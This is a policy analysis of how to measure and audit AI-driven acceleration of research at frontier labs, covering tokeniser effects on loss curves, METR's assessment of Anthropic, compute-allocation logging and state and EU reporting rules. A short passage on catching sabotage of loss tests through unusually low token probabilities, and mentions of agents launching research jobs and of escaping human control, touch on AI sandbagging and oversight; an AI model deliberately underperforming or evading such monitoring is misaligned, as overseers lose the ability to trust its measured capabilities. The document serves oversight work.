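The same problem can affect one company's figures over time. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the published curve doesn't correct for this. If the new tokeniser split the test code into 3% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.938 instead of 0.91. That difference is more than a year's progress at the old pace, so it could have made progress appear to stall in 2024. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in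 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

According to oaoage, Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two labs' curves are comparable. But slopes also depend on how each lab's tokeniser splits text. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 320, a fall in loss of 0.156 per token for the first is the same improvement as a fall of about 0.122 for the second. Comparing each lab's pace with its own earlier pace avoids this problem, as long as the lab keeps the same tokeniser and test set.

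### What a common test set would need

Ivanov's study of open models is a small working example. It used nine collections of text written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenisers. Results on the three broad mixes agreed closely, but results on individual collections didn't always agree as well. A common test should therefore include several kinds of text, so that a lab can't improve its result much by training heavily on one of them.

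The test text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it far too well. Testers would also need to replace the text regularly and score some older models on both the old and new versions, or they couldn't tell whether a sudden change came from the models or the text. The rules would have to specify how much preceding text a model can see, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. They would also have to define where pretraining ends, or a lab could report the loss of an early version and count the rest of pretraining as something else.

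The test would also need to be precise. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.013 a month at the 2026 pace, but by less than 0.002 a month at the earlier pace. With a standard error of 0.005, testers could have seen a gap of two standard errors within a month of the break, if OpenAI had a new model for them to test. Detecting a change that small on an ECI-style index would be much harder.

To catch sabotage, testers could look for strangely low probabilities on ordinary tokens. They could also briefly train a copy of the model on similar text. If its loss fell much further than other models' did, the loss measured before this training was probably too high.

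All of this requires access to the base model and the probabilities it assigns to each token. Ivanov could get both because anyone can download open models, but the leading companies don't normally offer either to customers. If a lab ran the test itself, it would see the secret text and could train on it before the next round. Evaluators working inside the lab could run the test without handing over the text and check that the model they measured was the one the company was using.

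## Outside audits of how much AI speeds up a lab's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far to measure a software-driven speed-up from inside a lab. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence out of the published version.

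### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list, which adds forecasts for a future model and measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

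*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and Anthropic didn't offer. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had produced. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

### Measuring the speed-up

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Online notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The test for a speed-up fits two lines, as researchers did with the public ECI, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

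METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Its chart shows scores rising about 29 points a year in the later period, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier one. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic are too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

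Most of the team still judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, partly because of evidence that readers can't see. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear goals and gradable results. Anthropic's models are getting close to the top scores on many of the index's benchmarks, so the index may become less reliable.

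### How METR argued for a cause

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Other possible causes include hiring, better methods that people found without much help from AI, and AI doing more of the work.

The interviews suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. But of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). A third favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

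METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw early signs of it doing so.

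The 80% figure is much harder to check than the 1.9 figure. Anyone with the scores could refit the two lines, but the reasons for attributing most of the change to AI are largely redacted. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes, so it wasn't simply confirming its own forecast.

### Was it one step to a larger model?

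Judging by its price, Claude Mythos Preview was probably larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Anthropic calculated that it was 5.8 points above the trend through Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1 point above the same line. A single jump in model size would produce this pattern. Drawing a straight line through such a jump would make it look like a lasting change of pace.

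If there was only a single jump, later models' scores should continue from a higher level at the old pace of 15 points a year. If the pace also changed, they should rise faster. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone were consistent with a single jump, but newer internal models were not. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress could have both jumped at Mythos and sped up afterward. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Allowing ten weeks for the model to affect later research raised the figure to 1.69.

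| Analysis | Later pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4× |
| Anthropic, before the newest internal models | about 1.7× |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63× |
| dprkay, jump and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69× |

At 1.63 times the old pace, scores would rise about 12 points in six months, less than 5 points more than at the old pace. That difference is small when each score may be off by a couple of points. Testing more models over a longer period would do more to establish whether the pace has increased than fitting the trend lines differently.

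Progress also sped up among Anthropic's other models. Excluding models thought to be in the Mythos class, dprkay found a recent slope of almost 35 points a year. Training smaller models on Mythos's outputs could explain part of this, and smaller models can't keep gaining on larger ones forever. But the rise makes it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to one unusually large model.

METR's statement about compute doesn't rule out a jump in size. As dprkay points out, it could mean only that training compute did not start growing faster, in which case one model could still have taken much more compute than the releases around it. A chart of each model's training compute would show whether Mythos was such an exception. METR saw relevant figures that readers can't see.

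### Did Anthropic catch up with OpenAI?

The other main explanation, which nostalgebraist favours, is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 shows up in the public scores even when internal models are left out. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration across the industry, the leading labs should have sped up twice and should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace once.

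SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so its gains over about 18 months came from post-training. During that period, Anthropic got significant gains from larger pretraining runs. A company that had put less into reinforcement learning would have had more room to gain from it later. METR's lower figure for all developers fits this account, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration would already be part of the old pace.

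METR's estimate partly allows for this objection, since METR accepts that other causes contributed heavily in late 2025. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI explains most of why progress was still fast a year later, whatever started it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Reinforcement learning also leaves some facts unexplained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had reasoning training in February 2025, yet its 10-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet took eight months, which is about 15 points a year, the same as the old pace. The late break would therefore have to come from a big increase in the scale of reinforcement learning rather than its first use. Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which later training stages can't explain but a larger model could. The two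 rival accounts together thus explain more of the evidence than either does alone.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without any increase in research effort. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, Anthropic's pace should level off as the company exhausts those gains. If AI assistance was the main cause, better models should keep raising the pace, and OpenAI should show a second acceleration from the same kind of help. The public capability index showed no such acceleration at OpenAI in early 2026, although OpenAI's pretraining loss did start falling much faster. An audit of Anthropic alone can't settle the question, because the comparison also requires evidence about OpenAI.

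### What staff surveys can show

Before METR's assessment, much of the public evidence came from asking employees how much AI helped them. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey added little because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the replies. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more when few people respond.

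METR also thought the report had asked about the wrong threshold, because AI could speed up research a great deal, and bring some of the same dangers, well before it could do all the work. Still, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and the model's record after release gave better evidence. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, along with other measures that could give an earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research skills and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

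Controlled trials avoid some problems with surveys but are becoming harder to run. In an early-2025 trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thinks that developers now work faster with AI than they did then, but says its later data are very weak evidence of how much faster. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

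The speedups that staff report have grown very large. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

A reported speed-up multiple also needs a definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier fourfold figure. Taken literally, that figure would mean AI helped the company as much as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour of work, including time for meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely at the time. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

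### What eight times as much code means

Counts of merged code don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

The rest of a researcher's job limits the gain as well. Suppose someone used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and studying results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the old week's work takes

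20 / 8 + 20 = 22.5 hours

The researcher can therefore do 40 / 22.5, or about 1.8, times as much work. Even if coding took no time, output could only double. If coding had taken just a quarter of the week, making it eight times as fast would raise output by a factor of 1.3.

This calculation assumes that each project needs as much code as before. But in that case, a researcher who finished 1.8 times as many projects would merge only 1.8 times as much code. To merge eight times as much, researchers must be writing about 4.5 times as much code for each project. They may be using the extra code to run experiments that nobody had time for before, or the AI may be writing longer programs than necessary.

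A more generous calculation lets extra code make up for some of the other work. If the two matter equally,

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code grows only fourfold and output doubles. Kwa (2026), of METR, found that output more than doubled in every economic model considered, assuming the new code was as good and as compact as the old. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

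Cotra uses similar reasoning in the other direction, inferring the speed of a company's researchers from its pace of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, because they have to supply all of the acceleration. If research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

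Ten is close to the 12 that employees reported, but the match could be a coincidence. A threefold increase in research output would take only about five times the labour if labour mattered twice as much as computing, and 27 times if it mattered half as much. Still, the calculation shows that a twelvefold personal speed-up and a twofold company speed-up can both be true.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

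Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning if AI automation is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It also reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code that staff merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

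METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

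METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. After reading the later assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its IPO filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

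The choice of baseline could determine whether the measured speedup counts as a doubling. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that earlier pace was 17 points a year rather than 15, a pace of 29 would be 1.7 times the baseline instead of 1.9. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But the policy also counts an acceleration that Anthropic only expects, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait until the measured ratio reaches two.

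The published scores have an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic was above or below the warning threshold. They do show that the company was close to it, and such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the evidence is certain.

### What auditors need

The assessment depended on unreleased models. When the newest ones were left out, the estimate was lower and a single jump at Mythos was more plausible. Auditors also need to know when each model entered general use inside the company. Testing the models directly would let auditors check the developer's scores and look for gains that its benchmarks miss.

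Auditors also need training-compute figures for each model. Otherwise they can't tell better methods from a larger training run, or an unusual model from a change in the trend. METR had enough data to rule out faster growth in compute, but before it had reached a conclusion on how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, Anthropic withdrew from that planned check.

METR's terms fell furthest short on the right to publish. METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, but Anthropic alone decided what to remove. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over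 the next year. Readers have to take this conclusion, one of METR's most important, largely on trust.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a description of a new training method could help other developers make the same jump that an auditor is looking for. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on similar grounds. Auditors could often publish the size of a change without the method behind it. For example, they could report that algorithmic efficiency had grown three times as fast as in the previous year, without giving the training recipe or the loss.

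Some evidence would still be too sensitive to publish, but a second group of experts or a government office could check it privately. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

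A voluntary audit leaves the auditor dependent on the company it examines. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Few people outside the labs know enough to do these audits, so such conflicts will be common.

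## Records of how labs spend their research computing

An auditor could learn something about a lab's research without seeing its secret methods by checking how the lab uses its chips. Researchers usually run experiments to find better methods, and those experiments use computing that could otherwise serve customers. Even if the number of chips stays the same, a lab's records can show how much chip time goes to research. But the experiment behind an important discovery may be too small to stand out in these records.

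### How much computing a new method takes

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. The experiments for a method of training models to predict several tokens at once used the most compute, almost 10,000 times as much as those for the transformer.

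Nine of the 36 took negligible compute. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, for example by dividing a model among chips better, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still need many chips for a short time, and one used hardware with the combined peak speed of about 480 H100s.

Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more than eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. This suggests that limits on compute alone wouldn't slow the search for better methods very much. However, only 23 of the innovations have a hardware figure, and 13 of those fall within the eight-chip limit. Most of the innovations that took more than 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s about a year, have no hardware figure.

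Excluding the nine innovations that used the least compute, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year. If these trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Part of the growth probably came from researchers having more chips, so it doesn't prove that new ideas need that much compute.

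These amounts are tiny for a leading lab. The published experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's capacity that wasn't serving users could have done that in about 75 minutes. The papers leave out failed experiments and many later tests at larger scale, but even a total a hundred times as high would take only about five days. Barnett's data also exclude post-training and unpublished methods. A chart of a lab's total computing is therefore very unlikely to reveal a single discovery.

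### What could change when the number of chips doesn't

A broad speed-up in research is more likely to show than one discovery. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI increases research labour tenfold and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If the lab also provides ten times the compute, progress becomes ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a lab with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

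A lab with a fixed number of chips can give research more computing only by taking it from other uses. Suppose research already uses 66% of the lab's capacity and 7% is idle. Moving the remaining 27% to research would raise its share to 93%, or 1.4 times as much computing. In Tadepalli's model, that would make progress only 17% faster. If the pace of progress doubled, the records would show that reallocation explained very little of the increase, and that better ideas or more research labour probably explained the rest.

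The split within research computing may be more revealing, because AI systems that do research also use chips. During one week in July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If the 12% share rose sharply while the number of chips stayed the same, that would suggest AI was taking over more of the research, but one week's figures can't show a trend.

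Anthropic published these estimates in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading labs to coordinate on slowing down. Compute allocation is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. The company wrote that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

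### Logging and classifying the work

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed turning such figures into regular, audited reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants labs to slow down. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explained how the reports could work.

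First, each company would log all its computing. Every entry would give the type of chip, the time it ran and the number of chip-hours, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
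| Running models inside the company | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, and the work it monitors |

The log would leave out transcripts the company has agreed not to keep. The links between jobs and agents would be particularly useful because they would let an auditor calculate how much research computing AI agents had started without a person launching each job.

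The company would then convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by comparing the chips' peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. By its conversion, 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips count as about 243,000 H100-hours, while the same number of hours on Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about 63,000. A company could make its research appear to grow or shrink by changing its conversion rates, so Dean and Larsen would require it to publish those rates.

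Next, AI systems and human reviewers would decide which work counts as capabilities research. This includes any work that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. Finally, the company would estimate how much computing capacity was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

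Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented breakdowns, one for a company working at full speed and one for a company that has moved computing away from capabilities research:

| Use of computing | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
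| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards capabilities, so that total falls from 66% to 20%.

The full-speed example looks fairly realistic. Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). But these figures are in dollars, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing on different chips.

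### Publishing and checking the figures

Under the proposal, a company might publish its breakdown every two weeks. It would explain how it made and audited the estimate, how large the error could be, and which discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

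That sample gives readers a way to test the classification. If a share m of the computing in that category is in the wrong place, the chance of at least one misclassified project appearing among 30 is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰

If 10% of the records are wrong, a report's sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 45% for a single report, but almost certain over six months of fortnightly reports with new samples. Someone still has to recognise the mistake from a short description.

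Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Companies would later move the disclosures to financial filings or mandatory reports with stronger penalties for false statements. That move might also encourage better internal checks, because directors wouldn't want to publish a false figure by accident.

An outside auditor would verify each report. According to Lifland, the auditor would check whether the computing they can see matches the published breakdown and whether the company has any other computing. The first check requires access to the logs and the work behind them. The second requires a reliable count of the company's chips, including those it rents. Outside estimates aren't precise enough to provide that count. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to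 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor key measures, including compute allocation. The organisations could compare their findings, which might make each less dependent on the company's explanations.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic logging and disclosure would be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company had strong reasons to misreport, but nobody has tested this design at a lab.

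If 6% means a share of all the company's computing, it would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. That is roughly OpenAI's entire capacity two years earlier, and enough to repeat all the published experiments in Barnett's study in about ten hours. An audit this accurate could detect a large change in research effort but still miss the work behind an important discovery.

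### What a 15% limit might do

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably be too short to make AI safe, and want governments to use that time to set up a more lasting system. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

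Tadepalli's equation gives a rough estimate that cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of a fixed stock would slow software progress to about half its previous pace if research labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be greater if AI did most of the research, because the cut would also leave less compute to run AI researchers. If AI did all of it, progress would fall to about 23% of its previous pace.

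An audit error matters less here than in spotting a discovery. With labour held constant, a true share of 21% instead of 15% would make software progress about 16% faster than intended.

But a company that keeps adding chips can make up for a smaller share. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its total computing grew fourfold a year, as its spending has, then after about 13 months 15% of the new total would be as much computing as the original 66%. Without new chips, the reduction would last as long as the limit did. Reports would therefore need to give the total as well as the percentages.

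### Where capabilities research begins

Much of the system depends on the category of "capabilities activities", which nobody can define precisely. For example, an experiment that makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor may also improve its answers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no classification can identify exactly which work will turn out to matter. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently, that still works when companies adjust their activities to fit it, and that slows AI progress when companies do less of what it covers.

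A definition of capabilities research that covered everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to do safety research and serve customers, and serving customers lets the public see what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

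Under this approach, safety researchers whose work also improves a model would have to compete with everyone else for the limited computing, so a company might drop some useful safety projects. For detecting a change of pace, keeping the definition consistent matters more than which definition is used. If reviewers changed the definition, they could apply the new one to old log entries to avoid mistaking the change for a shift in research.

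*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, would avoid most of these judgements. It would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions, leaving only 5% for everything else. A company could still label capabilities research as safety work, but its competitors could then copy the results.

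Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for limiting total research but risky for detecting a jump, since a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's study took hardly any compute. But labs usually test a promising method at larger scales before relying on it. An auditor could look for code that first appears in a small experiment and then in a series of much bigger ones, which might reveal a breakthrough before the lab trains a new model with it.

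### Secrecy and results

Those same logs contain some of a lab's most valuable secrets, including its code and datasets. A company that gave METR access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative is unlikely to make much of this public. The proposed reports would need to reveal far less, because they give overall shares and describe only projects outside the capabilities category. Even so, competitors could infer from a sudden change in a fortnightly figure that a large training run had begun. Auditors could see the figures immediately and publish them a few months later, though that would delay any public warning.

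Allocation records show how much computing a lab devotes to capabilities research, but not what that research achieves. Two labs could each spend 64% of their computing on it for a year, and only one might find a method that is ten times as efficient. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that governments or outside evaluators also test internal models, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index with private benchmarks. If scores rose much faster than usual while research computing stayed the same, auditors would have good reason to look for a better method or a large increase in AI labour.

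Allocation records could also give a warning before test scores change. If labs delayed training runs but continued their research, unused improvements could build up, as they could under a cap on pretraining loss. Lifland calls this problem a "software overhang". Tests might show little change during the delay because there would be no new model to test, but the records would still show a large share of computing going to capabilities research.

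## Reporting rules for improvements after training

Auditors and regulators can investigate an unusual improvement only if they have a reason to look. Most reporting laws apply when a company trains a model above a compute threshold or releases one. A lab can make an existing model much better and let only its own staff use it.

### A hypothetical improvement

Suppose a lab sells a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scores 170 on the ECI. The lab uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, and the score rises to 185. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that is slightly more than a year's progress with 10% more compute. Based on the usual relationship between ECI scores and time horizons, the improved version could handle tasks about ten times as long. Staff start using it for research on 1 February 2027, and four months later the lab still hasn't released it.

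The lab earns more than $500 million a year and does business in California, New York and the EU. It has signed the EU's code of practice and joined the US government's voluntary schemes.

### What the EU requires

The lab notified the European Commission when its original model crossed the EU's compute threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, anything the same developer does to a model after starting its main pretraining run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The extra reinforcement learning therefore doesn't create a new model that requires its own notification.

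The guidelines set a separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the lab had made its model available for download, another company could gain the same 15 points with the same reinforcement learning without exceeding that threshold.

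If the company doesn't know the original compute total and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same modification would then be well over the limit. So a company's duties could depend on whether the original developer disclosed its compute.

Under the code of practice, further post-training can be a reason to update a model's risk report, which goes to the Commission's AI Office. But a lab could argue that the version on sale hasn't changed, so the case for its safety still holds. On that reading, even the six-monthly update wouldn't be due. The lab would still have to run lighter tests during development but could keep the results to itself for now.

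It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the internal version separately. Ansari cites Pistillo's finding that there are only narrow exceptions for AI systems that companies use internally, but adds that the practical side of these duties is undeveloped. One exception, in the Act's recitals, is for a model used only in internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether research on a lab's next product is essential to its current ones. The AI Office can demand information from the lab, but it might not know to ask during the four months.

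### What California and New York require

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count. The company describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

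A different part of the law does cover internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If the lab last filed on 31 January, its next summary would be due at the end of April, after three months of internal use. On a six-month schedule, it would be due at the end of July, two months after the example period ends.

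The summary might not mention the jump. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. These include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping human control. The lab could reasonably conclude that the improved model poses little risk of this kind and leave out its ECI score.

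If the lab hasn't assessed the improved version, it has no assessment to summarise. The law requires the lab's framework to explain how the lab assesses risks from internal use, and the lab can face a penalty for breaking that framework. But if the framework requires a new assessment only after a new pretraining run, it won't cover this improvement.

The summaries also cover only models above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the original model had taken 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the extra reinforcement learning would bring the total to 9 × 10²⁵, and the lab wouldn't have to give California a summary however capable the model became. Given McCandlish's disclosure, many of Anthropic's 2026 models could be in this position.

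New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and will require similar summaries starting in January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Labs must send them to the state's Department of Financial Services every three months unless the department agrees to a different schedule. Unlike California's agency, the department has broad power to write rules for applying the act, so it might be able to require labs to include test scores or list major modifications without a new law.

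New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The act might cover an unreleased model if staff in a New York office used it, but not if all the work took place in California.

Both states also require companies to report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A large gain in capability isn't an incident under either law. The state rules may not last. DWT notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

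### The US government's voluntary schemes

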